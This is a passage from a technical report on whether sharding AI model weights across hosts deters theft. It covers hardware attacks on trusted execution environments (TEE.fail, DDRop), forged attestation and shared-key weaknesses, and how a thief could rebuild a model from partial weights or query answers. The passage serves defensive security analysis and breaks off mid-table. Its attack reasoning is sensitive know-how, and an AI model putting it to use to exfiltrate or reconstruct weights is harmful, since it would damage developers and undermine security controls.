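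RAND's summary tables for levels 1 to 4 do not list splitting weights among hosts as a weight-security measure. The measures they list include encryption, restricted access, monitoring and, at level 4, hardware limits on how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. RAND does call for two independent security layers from level 3 upwards, but sharding could hardly count as one of them in a cluster where the same credential gives access to every host.

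At level 2, RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. This is compatible with sharding, because an operator can keep few replicas and still split each one across servers. But the advice counts against keeping many replicas.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial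 Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal notes, however, that in its own August 2026 risk report, Anthropic places sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days outside the scope of its current protections. Anthropic adds there that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate 2026 analysis, also puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3.

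The rating covers each company's overall protection of its weights, including physical security and staff access, so it does not show how either company divides its models or how far an intruder on one host could get. It does imply that a capable state could probably enter their systems. Such a state is also the attacker most likely to know of a flaw it can exploit on every host, so spreading each model over more machines would not make up for a low rating.

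Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. All three measures would reduce weaknesses that the hosts in a cluster share, but they could slow the development of new models.

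## Physical access to one server: the TEE.fail attack

Sharding should hinder thieves most when they have to physically open each server, because every missing shard means another machine to tamper with. Such thieves matter mostly in clusters that use trusted execution environments, where even an intruder who controls the operating system may have to attack the hardware, whereas in other clusters anyone with administrator access can copy weights from a host's memory remotely.

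The simplest physical attack is to steal a server. The thief would get little from the GPUs, because their memory loses its contents without power. Drives keep their data, however, so one stolen server could contain the whole model if the operator had stored an unencrypted checkpoint on it. TEE.fail instead attacks a server while it is running. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed it on 28 October 2025.

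### What the researchers recovered

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's main memory and its processor and records the encrypted data passing between them. The processor encrypts the same value at the same address the same way every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys from them.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts. They also needed control of the host's operating system, so a technician with physical access but no login could not have carried out the attack.

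| Protection | What the team obtained |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that vouches for a processor's attestations, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | A passed attestation for work that ran with no protection at all |

NVIDIA's GPU protection failed because it relies on a trusted execution environment in the main processor. With forged Intel evidence, the team could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

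The attack did not read GPU memory, which holds the weights while a model serves requests. That memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists probing the memory as outside the threat model because doing so is physically destructive. The attack's method of reading encrypted memory would also work poorly on weights in main memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary of encrypted values for data that takes few possible values. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight two-byte weights, which together can take too many values for a dictionary. The threat to weights therefore comes mainly from stolen keys.

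### Whose problem it is

Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the affected processors. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting such attacks, it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

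These answers leave a gap in NVIDIA's protection, because NVIDIA aims to stop a kind of attack that Intel and AMD, whose processors it relies on, do not commit to stopping. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), published two months before the disclosure, lists protection against "basic physical attacks", including devices that tap main memory, as a goal. The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and leaves the encryption of main memory to the processor's maker.

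The gap matters most to developers who rent their hardware, because the owner's staff have physical access to it. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run sensitive models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the developer as operating and verifying the environment and places the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, but the provider's technicians can still open the servers.

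### One visit per host

If each host can decrypt only its own shard, an attack on one host yields only that shard. The table compares three layouts from earlier sections. It assumes that the thief already controls the hosts' operating systems and knows what each machine holds. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, which the table uses as the time per host. The last column assumes a 5 percent chance that someone notices any given visit.

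| Host attacked | Share of the model on it | Hosts to visit for the whole model | Time | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single server with a full replica of DeepSeek-V3 | All | 1 | 15 minutes | 5% |
| One of 4 prefill hosts for DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 30% | 4 | 1 hour | 19% |
| One of 16 pipeline stages of Llama 3 405B | About 6% | 16 | 4 hours | 56% |

The cost of equipment hardly affects the comparison, because sixteen sets would cost less than $16,000 and a thief could reuse one. The number of visits matters more. Each visit requires access to the room, an excuse to open the machine and probably a shutdown to fit the device. Stopping one host in a pipeline also interrupts the whole replica. A technician might explain one interruption as a repair, but sixteen, each on a host with a different stage, would be much harder to explain.

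Independent detection is also a more plausible assumption here than for software intrusions, because each visit is a new chance for guards, cameras or colleagues to notice something. But a trusted technician who works alone at night may face little scrutiny on any visit.

A newer attack makes each visit easier. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. The device makes a server silently keep old data in memory instead of storing new data. Earlier devices for this type of memory were easier to notice because they needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, and after one brief visit the attacker does everything else in software. Like TEE.fail, it assumes the attacker controls the host's system software.

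DDRop can expose a protected virtual machine's memory as well as keys. On Intel TDX in its default setting, the researchers switched the virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory unencrypted. If a serving system keeps every expert in each host's ordinary memory, as vExpert does, this attack on one host could expose nearly the whole model. If the weights are only on the GPUs, a thief could probably still decrypt the host's shard as it loads, because the virtual machine's memory contains the key that encrypts traffic to the GPUs.

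De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering, insiders and legal compulsion as ways to get physical access. Someone who tampers with servers in a factory or warehouse could fit a device to every machine in a shipment without visiting the data centre. A government that can compel a data-centre owner to cooperate may get access to all the hosts at once. For these attackers, reaching sixteen hosts may take little more effort than reaching one.

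### Forged attestation and the model's keys

The numbers in the table also depend on how the operator manages keys. Suppose one key decrypts the whole model, and a key server releases it to any machine with a valid attestation. A thief could buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to forge an attestation and request the model's key. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, perhaps from shared storage or a stolen backup, but would not need to visit any of the operator's hosts, so the number of hosts to visit would fall to zero in all three rows.

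A shared key is dangerous even if nobody forges an attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested Secret, a blockchain network that keeps contracts confidential with a master key shared by all its machines. They extracted one machine's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality across the entire network. They did not need that machine's attestation key. A serving cluster whose hosts all hold the same model key could fail in the same way, no matter how many servers the weights were split across.

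Separate keys for each shard are not enough if the key server gives any machine that appears genuine whichever key it requests, because one forged machine could then request all sixteen in turn. The key server also needs a list of approved processors and the shard each may decrypt.

Chuang and colleagues recommend approving individual processors that are in physically secure places, and report that some blockchain projects are adopting this measure. It limits forgery because an extracted key is tied to one processor. A thief who took the key from the host with stage 5 could impersonate that host and get stage 5, but would have to attack another host to get stage 6. A server bought for the attack would not be approved.

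The key server must also verify that it is communicating with the listed machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol establishes what software a server runs, but an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Even with a list of approved processors, the wrong machine could therefore receive a key unless the operator closes this gap separately.

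When a host takes over another stage and the operator updates the list, a thief who has stolen the host's attestation key could use it to request the new shard as well.

### When nobody has to visit

Some recent attacks break trusted execution environments without physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor, the program that runs a host's virtual machines, read those machines' protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another, in which privileged software recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned this second attack CVE-2026-40671.

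NVIDIA's confidential mode for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can use either AMD or Intel processors, so these flaws could affect clusters that serve AI models. An intruder with an administrator's credentials could run such an attack on every vulnerable host at once. Each host would then take as little effort to attack as with the vLLM flaw, until the operator installed a fix or replaced the processors. The thief needs one visit for each shard, as listed in the table, only while the software protections work.

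### From the host to the rack

The newest NVIDIA hardware extends protection beyond a single server. On Hopper, one protected virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs in a server, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, though Nertney and Mandakolathur still give the limit as eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72 combines a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into what NVIDIA calls a "unified security domain". VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network.

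This encryption should stop a thief from reading activations or weights by tapping the cables between trays. The devices used for TEE.fail and DDRop would not fit the rack's processors. They were made for DDR5 modules, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* lists LPDDR5x memory for the Vera processor. Someone could still design another device to tap that memory. On its product page, NVIDIA promises protection for models in use but gives no physical threat model for the rack.

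Key management determines whether the rack replaces the host as the unit that must be trusted. If each tray proves its identity separately and can decrypt only its own shard, a thief who breaks into one tray still gets one shard. If a key server treats the rack as one machine and gives it the key to the whole model, every tray that can use the key must be trusted, and a successful attack on any of them could expose the whole model. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a repost of NVIDIA's technical description, presents the rack as one coherent machine, and operators may find it natural to manage its keys the same way.

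This choice is important because one rack can hold several complete replicas of a model. A replica of Kimi K3 takes eight of the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack, so the rack has room for nine. If the whole rack shares a key, spreading each replica over more trays gives no protection against a thief who can extract that key from one tray. The operator would have to split each replica between racks with different keys to make the thief break into a second machine. That would put part of each replica's traffic on the slower network between racks.

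## What part of a model is worth: DeepMind's tests and later work

A thief who breaks into one host or tray often gets only part of a model, and most partial models do not work as they are. The thief can join the remaining parts or train replacements for the missing ones. Either way, the stolen weights are worth roughly the training they save compared with building a similar model from scratch.

### DeepMind's hardness score

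In 2018, before today's large language models existed, researchers at the AI company DeepMind measured that saving in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues). They wanted two parties to share control of a model. If one party holds the first layer and the other holds the rest, neither can run or train the model alone. Cryptographic methods can give the same control, but they make each multiplication take more than 24 times as long. Splitting adds little overhead, but it protects one party's layers only if the other party cannot easily rebuild them. The team called this rebuilding model completion.

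The adversary in their tests has everything except the missing weights. That includes all the training data or, for an agent that learns by playing a game, the game itself. The hardness of completion is its cost divided by the original cost of reaching the same performance:

H(α) = C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α), where ℓ_α = α × ℓ* + (1 − α) × ℓ₀.

Here ℓ₀ is the untrained model's error, ℓ* is the trained model's lowest error, and α sets a target between them. C is the number of steps the original training took to reach the target, and C′ is the number the fastest available retraining method takes. If the original training took 100,000 steps and retraining takes 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. The hardness cannot exceed 1, because a thief can always ignore the stolen weights and train from scratch.

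The team trained two image classifiers and three game-playing agents, then reset one layer or block at a time to random values. After each reset, they tried retraining the whole network and retraining only the reset part. The table uses whichever method took less compute and gives the range of median scores across the reset parts.

| Network | Task | Hardness of full recovery | Hardness of half recovery |
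|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying photographs | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | Classifying photographs | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | Atari games | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, without its stored experience | Atari games | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
| IMPALA | Tasks in a 3D simulator | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

Full recovery took about 40 percent of the original training in many cases, compared with the 60 percent that Long and colleagues report for mismatched shards in their purpose-built defence. The image classifiers regained half their performance with much less training, but the agents often did not.

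The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard they were to replace. AlexNet's largest layer holds 65 percent of its weights and its first layer holds 0.14 percent, yet they were about equally hard to replace (0.41 and 0.39). In A3C, the first layer has less than 1 percent of the weights but was twice as hard to replace as the layer with 93 percent (0.66 against 0.33). So a layer's position can matter more than its size, at least in A3C.

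The classifiers' scores may be so uniform because of the training schedule. Networks usually reach their best accuracy only after the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, falls. ResNet50's original training ran for at most 60,000 steps, so a score of 0.35 means recovery took at most 21,000 steps. The team last cut the learning rate at step 20,000. AlexNet's recovery also seems to have come soon after a scheduled cut. A thief who lowered the rate earlier might have finished sooner, whichever layer was missing. Martic and colleagues call their scores upper bounds and think much faster methods probably exist.

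Agents were harder to complete because they learn from their own play, and an agent with a reset layer plays badly. Rainbow stores its recent games. When the team kept the trained agent's stored games, the hardness of full recovery fell from about 0.7 to between 0.39 and 0.52. Similarly, records of a language model's successful attempts during reinforcement learning could help a thief who has only some of the weights.

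### Language models with missing layers

Each layer of a language model adds a correction to a running total. If xₗ is the total that enters layer l, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

When the correction fₗ is small, the next layer receives nearly the same input with or without layer l. ResNet50 has similar connections, which may explain why it regained partial performance so easily.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this property to shrink models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They ran each model on sample text, found the block of layers whose output most resembled its input, and deleted that block. Brief retraining on one GPU then repaired the join between the remaining layers. They tested the shrunken models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

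| Model family | Share of layers removed before the score collapsed to guessing |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | About 35% |
| Phi-2 | About 25% |
| Qwen | About 20% |

A model with half its layers can thus keep most of its knowledge, but its reasoning is more fragile. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as soon as the team removed any layers.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by removing one layer at a time from models with seven or eight billion weights. Removing some layers made almost no difference, but removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding. The team also gave the models arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Llama's accuracy fell when they removed layers near the middle,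 so the model had lost some ability to do arithmetic, as well as the ability to write out a long solution.

Which layers a thief holds also matters. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one. The shortened model performed badly at first, but after the same short retraining it nearly matched the one produced by careful selection. A thief could follow this rule without having the whole model, as long as the stolen part included the early layers and the last one.

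In a two-stage pipeline, such as Lambda's set-up for Kimi K3, the first host has the early layers and the second has the later ones, including the last. If K3 behaved like Llama-2, the first host would be the better one to steal from, because a thief would have to replace only the output end. But none of these studies tested K3, and a model as sensitive as Qwen would probably need much more training to work after losing either half.

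*When Attention Collapses* (2024) describes another use for early layers. The method starts a small model with the first layers, token table and output layer of a larger one, then adds more of the larger model's layers if training falls short. The small models trained faster and matched the larger model's final error with far fewer layers. One example used the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, which is tiny by current standards. A thief with the first stage of a pipeline might do something similar and get a good small model, but not the original.

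### Language models with missing experts

Removing experts can do surprisingly little harm. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, removed up to half of the experts in every layer without any retraining. Their method, REAP, ranks experts by how much they contribute when the router picks them:

S = the average of g × ‖f‖ over the tokens that the expert processes,

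where g is the weight that the router gives the expert and ‖f‖ is the size of the expert's output. Averaging over only those tokens protects specialists that the router seldom picks but that have a strong effect when it does. An older and simpler method keeps the experts that the router picks most often.

The team tested both methods on two large models. The table shows the share of real software problems each model solved in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard coding test.

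| Experts kept | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.0% | 55.4% |
| The half that REAP ranked highest | 52.2% | 57.6% |
| The half used most often | 0% | 0% |

REAP preserved coding better than other abilities. Kimi K2's average on multiple-choice tests fell from 78 to 64 percent, and its score for using tools over several turns of conversation fell from 36 to 16 percent.

These results suggest that the popular experts an intruder can collect through load balancing may be of little use. Kimi K2 solved none of the problems even when it kept the most popular three quarters of its experts. The intruder could retrain the model, which Lasby and colleagues did not do, but would need the missing specialists or a substitute for them.

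### Why pruning flatters the thief

Removing parts of a model to make it smaller is called pruning, and most pruning studies give an optimistic estimate of what a thief could do with part of a model. Engineers start with the whole model, run it on sample text, rank its parts, and remove those that matter least. A thief gets whatever parts the layout placed on one host, which are unlikely to be the best selection of that size.

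When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming examples to choose which experts to keep, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. They did not test an arbitrary half of the experts, which would be closer to what a host holds. An arbitrary half would probably do worse than REAP's half, but it is hard to guess whether it would do better or worse than the most popular half.

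Choosing which layers to keep helps less, since simply deleting the deepest ones worked well after retraining. But that rule still keeps a particular part of the model. Pruning studies also keep the token table at the start and the output layer at the end, and a host in the middle of a pipeline has neither.

### When a public model fills the gap

A partial copy of a secret model is much more useful to a thief if the owner built the model from a public one. Many companies take an open model and train it further on private data, which changes the weights without replacing them entirely. The thief can download the public model and use its weights to fill any gap in the stolen copy.

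Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this attack on small image classifiers in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They studied designs for phones and similar devices in which a trusted execution environment hides part of the model and an ordinary GPU runs the rest. The attacker copied the exposed weights, filled in the hidden ones with weights from the public model, and trained the result on the secret model's answers to a set of queries less than 1 percent the size of the training set. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies for one network, ResNet18, on a test with 100 image categories.

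| What the protected area hid | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| The last layer | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% |
| The largest 1 percent of the weights | 74.8% |
| A random fifth of the layers | 79.3% |
| Everything | 15.4% |

In the last case, the attacker had only the public model and the answers to the queries. Averaged across twelve combinations of network and test, the five designs that Zhang and colleagues examined let the attacker reach 3.8 to 4.3 times the accuracy of that baseline. Hiding more of the model helped, but how much was hard to predict. An owner hiding AlexNet's deepest layers had to protect all of the network's computation on two tests, and 39 percent of it on the other two, to remove the attacker's advantage.

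Later designs scramble the exposed weights, and researchers have broken several of those too. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked designs that reuse a small set of secret random numbers to save time. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes, without a public version of the protected model. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness common to several other schemes. Reordering and rescaling a matrix's columns doesn't change their directions, which still resemble those in the public model. Their attack worked on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, though it needs the public model.

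How much sharding protects a model depends on where the model came from. If a company fine-tunes an open model and splits it over four hosts, a thief who steals the weights on three can take the missing part from the public version and repair the copy with modest training. Even one host could hold much of what the fine-tuning added. If a developer trained its model from scratch and never released a closely related one, the thief has no public weights to replace the missing ones.

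### SLIP: hiding the most valuable part

Ordinary sharding divides a model by size. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a design mostly by Microsoft researchers, is instead meant to put as much of the model's value as possible into a very small part. A trusted machine keeps that part, and an untrusted one does most of the computation with the rest.

SLIP uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

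W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers. The factors σ shrink from the first piece to the last, and they shrink quickly in important layers of language models, so the first few pieces make up much of the matrix. The trusted machine keeps those pieces and gives the rest of the matrix to the untrusted machine.

The team removed pieces of Llama-2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small and measured the damage using perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. In some types of layer, removing fewer than ten pieces in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to several thousand. The team also skipped whole blocks and found that early ones mattered most.

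They then simulated a thief who had between 92 and 97.5 percent of Phi-2 and tried to restore it by fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, but the model did not recover. In tests by Gromov and colleagues, the same model still answered exam questions with up to about a quarter of its layers missing. The two teams used different measures, but the contrast is large. If the owner chooses which part to withhold, over 92 percent of a model can be less useful to a thief than 75 percent.

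However, the fine-tuning was light. It used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix. A well-funded thief could retrain all the weights on far more data. Even with light fine-tuning, versions that exposed more than 97.5 percent of the model were easier to restore.

Keeping the valuable part on another machine is not enough by itself, because the two machines must exchange activations. Suppose the untrusted machine saw both the input and the output of a divided matrix. After enough examples it could set up a system of linear equations and solve for the hidden part. SLIP prevents this with random masks:

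1. The trusted machine adds a random list of numbers r to the activations a, and sends a + r.
2. The untrusted machine multiplies this by its part of the matrix, W_D, and returns W_D(a + r).
3. The trusted machine subtracts W_D r, which it calculated beforehand, and adds the result from its own part of the matrix.

The output matches that of the undivided model. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a formal analysis of the design, concludes that the untrusted machine learns nothing about the model beyond what ordinary queries reveal. The analysis does not cover weak random numbers or leaks through side channels such as timing. The original proof also assumes that the exposed part doesn't help a thief, and the evidence for that assumption is experimental. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the designs that mask data in this way. Their attacks target other systems, but the results suggest that reusing masks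 to save time could be risky in SLIP too.

An operator could borrow part of this idea for a cluster by keeping the most valuable pieces of each matrix on a few closely guarded hosts and the bulk of the model on the others. But every important layer would then need an exchange with a guarded host. The SLIP paper estimates delays for only one arrangement, a small model divided between an edge device and a cloud server, so how much this would slow a busy cluster is unknown.

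### Slices, blocks and experts

Which parts of the model a thief would be missing depends on whether it is split by tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. With tensor parallelism over four hosts, as in the GB200 set-up for Kimi K3, a thief on one host would lack three quarters of the contributions in every layer, and the errors would build up from one layer to the next.

Martic and colleagues nevertheless expected such gaps to be easy to fill. They pointed to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it learns to work without them. They did not test the idea, and a network trained to handle random gaps may not handle losing the same three quarters of every layer.

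A block of consecutive layers has the advantage of keeping its internal structure, but its worth depends on its position in the model, and early blocks seem the most useful. Meta's interleaved schedule for Llama 3 405B weakens even the internal structure, because each layer stolen from a host would receive input from a layer it never followed in training.

On present evidence, a set of experts looks like the most useful part to steal, because it comes with the attention weights and normally the router, which gives the thief a complete path from input to output. REAP's results show that a mixture-of-experts model can work well with only half of its experts if they are the right ones. This advantage applies mainly to serving clusters, because training clusters such as DeepSeek's also divide the layers into pipeline stages.

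### From half a model to a sixteenth

Most of these experiments kept a far larger share of the model than a thief would get from one host. Each host in Meta's training cluster held about 6 percent of the model, and each of DeepSeek's decode hosts held about 9 percent. The next table lists the smallest shares the studies kept.

| Study | Share kept | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues | Half the experts, all other weights | Nearly full coding ability, without retraining |
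| Gromov and colleagues | A fifth of the layers of Llama-2-70B | Fair prediction of text after retraining, but only guesses on exam questions |
| *PanGu-π Pro* | About a seventh of a 7-billion-weight model | A better start for a small model than random weights |
| Martic and colleagues | 7 percent of A3C | Full recovery for a third of the training cost |

*PanGu-π Pro* (2024) describes an effort to build a good model with one billion weights. The developers started training from important layers and weights chosen from their larger model. This resembles stealing one seventh of a model, except that a thief could not pick the best seventh. The developers also used what they took to make a new small model rather than to rebuild the large one.

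The A3C result probably doesn't carry over to language models. It would be alarming if it did, because 7 percent of the weights is very close to a sixteenth, and having them cut the cost of recovering the model to a third. The whole A3C network had 1.3 million weights, about 320,000 times fewer than Llama 3 405B. Nearly all of them were in one layer, and the remaining 7 percent included the image-processing layers, which were the hardest to replace. A language model spreads its weights over dozens of similar layers, so no sixteenth of it is likely to be as hard to replace.

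Lasby and colleagues also mention earlier studies that removed more of a model's experts than theirs did. One removed up to 80 percent without retraining. Another removed experts gradually during fine-tuning until only one was left, and kept the model's quality on the task it was tuned for. A thief might therefore be able to make a specialised model from the experts on one DeepSeek decode host, which has 16 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, although the researchers in both studies, like Lasby and colleagues, started with the whole model and chose what to keep.

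None of these studies measures the cost of completing a large language model from a sixteenth of its weights, so even a rough estimate has to rest on assumptions. If every weight saved an equal share of the training, a sixteenth would save about 6 percent, or $6 million on a model that cost $100 million to train. If hardness stayed at 0.4, a sixteenth would save $60 million. The $6 million figure is more plausible for a middle stage of a pipeline, because the thief would have to train nearly the whole model around it. The hardness of 0.4 comes from experiments in which only one layer or block was missing, and there is little reason to expect it to hold when fifteen sixteenths of the model is missing.

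The saving would also be smaller for a thief without the training data. Martic and colleagues gave their adversary all of it, but a host that serves a model doesn't need to store any.

### Learning from the full model's answers

If customers can query the full model, a thief can partly make up for the missing weights by training the incomplete copy on the full model's answers. In the closest test of this, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained each one on answers from its complete version.

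With answers from the full model, one version of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 91 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, 26 percentage points more than with a public dataset's own answers. On tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarising, the full model's answers added 31 points with another dataset, but the model still kept only about 63 percent of its original performance.

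The team then made the test easier by retraining all the weights on the full models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. The scores are for new GSM8K problems.

| Model | Complete | After removing layers | After retraining on the full model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | Not given | 11.3% |

The retraining was small-scale, so a thief with more resources might recover more. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. Its makers had removed half the layers, then trained it on about 94 billion tokens with guidance from a complete model. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained it further, it scored only 24 percent on GSM8K. They treat this result as suggestive because the model's makers used different data and methods.

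At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 94 billion tokens of answers would cost $940,000. That is cheap compared with training a leading model, but an operator could notice a customer who bought so much. Refael and colleagues say that SLIP offers no protection against copying through queries, and that existing defences, such as limiting queries or adding noise to the answers, have no rigorous basis.

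A thief could do the same without stolen weights, so what matters is how much the weights add. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, they raised accuracy on the 100-category test from 15 percent to over 70. But that attacker had nearly all of the weights and filled in the rest from a public model. The model's answers may well be worth more than the weights to a thief who has only a sixteenth of a model trained from scratch.

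Queries can occasionally reveal weights directly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of several OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The attack relied on detailed token probabilities, which a provider can withhold. The recovered layer was correct only up to certain symmetries, so a thief might need to adjust it to fit stolen layers, and it would supply only one small part of the model.

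An intruder on a serving host can learn more than a customer can, because the host takes part in the computation. The intruder could send questions to the service and record the activations that reach the host. These activations make good training targets because the intruder can use them to train a replacement for one missing part at a time instead of the whole model. Gromov and colleagues suggest matching activations in a similar way to repair pruned models.

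How much the intruder sees depends on how the model is split. Under pipeline parallelism, the intruder sees only what enters and leaves the compromised host's own stage. Under tensor parallelism, the intruder can subtract the host's own share from each all-reduce to get the contribution of the missing slices. Under expert parallelism, the intruder sees both the inputs and the results of experts on other hosts. SLIP masks its activations to prevent an intruder from learning from them, but ordinary serving software does not. None of these studies measures how much this information would help an intruder against a large language model. If it helps a lot, slices and experts spread over several hosts would protect a model less than pipeline stages of the same size.

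## Splitting designed to prevent theft: Unextractable Protocol Models

Pluralis Research splits models partly to prevent theft, unlike the operators of the clusters described so far. It develops ways to train large models on computers owned by many different people, who would earn a share of what users later pay for access. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that this arrangement works only if no participant can ever obtain the full weights, because anyone who had them could run the model privately and the others would earn nothing.

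Unextractable Protocol Models, the design Long and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses pipeline parallelism with R replicas of each of S stages. A protocol (the rules that all participants' software follows) randomly assigns a machine from a larger pool to each of the R × S positions. Long and colleagues assume that no participant has enough machines to hold every stage at once. Only the weights have to stay secret, so the code and training data can be public.

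### An attacker who keeps rejoining

A participant who can't hold all the stages at once can still collect them over time. The attacker joins, copies a stage, leaves and joins again under another name until no stage is missing. If the protocol assigns positions afresh in every period, the chance of full coverage after T periods is

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S,

where p is the share of the pool's machines that the attacker controls. Each position has a chance of p of going to the attacker in any period. There are R × T chances to get a given stage, and the attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^(RT). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of getting that stage at least once, and raising the result to the power S gives the chance of getting every stage.

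Suppose the attacker controls 1 percent of the machines (p = 0.01) and the model has 32 stages with 10 replicas of each. On average, the attacker holds about three of the 320 positions at any moment. The chance that it has held every stage at least once is about 2 × 10⁻³³ after one period and 0.999 after 100 periods. Splitting the model therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can wait. It may fail in the same way against an intruder who waits on one host while a load balancer moves new experts there.

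### Changing the weights in every period

Long and colleagues change the weights so that stages from different periods don't fit together, while the model as a whole gives the same answers. They do not try to stop the attacker from collecting stages.

Suppose the first stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix V, and the second begins by multiplying the result by a matrix U. The output depends only on the product VU, which leaves room for a change that cancels out:

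1. The first machine generates a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹. Multiplying by one and then the other changes nothing, so VTT⁻¹U = VU.
2. The first machine replaces V with VT.
3. It sends the pair to the second machine, which replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both machines delete T and T⁻¹.
5. In the next period they repeat the process with a new random matrix, on top of the earlier ones.

The table shows three rounds with small matrices. A slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

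| Period | New random matrix | First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 2 / 3 4 | 1 0 / 2 1 | 5 2 / 11 4 |
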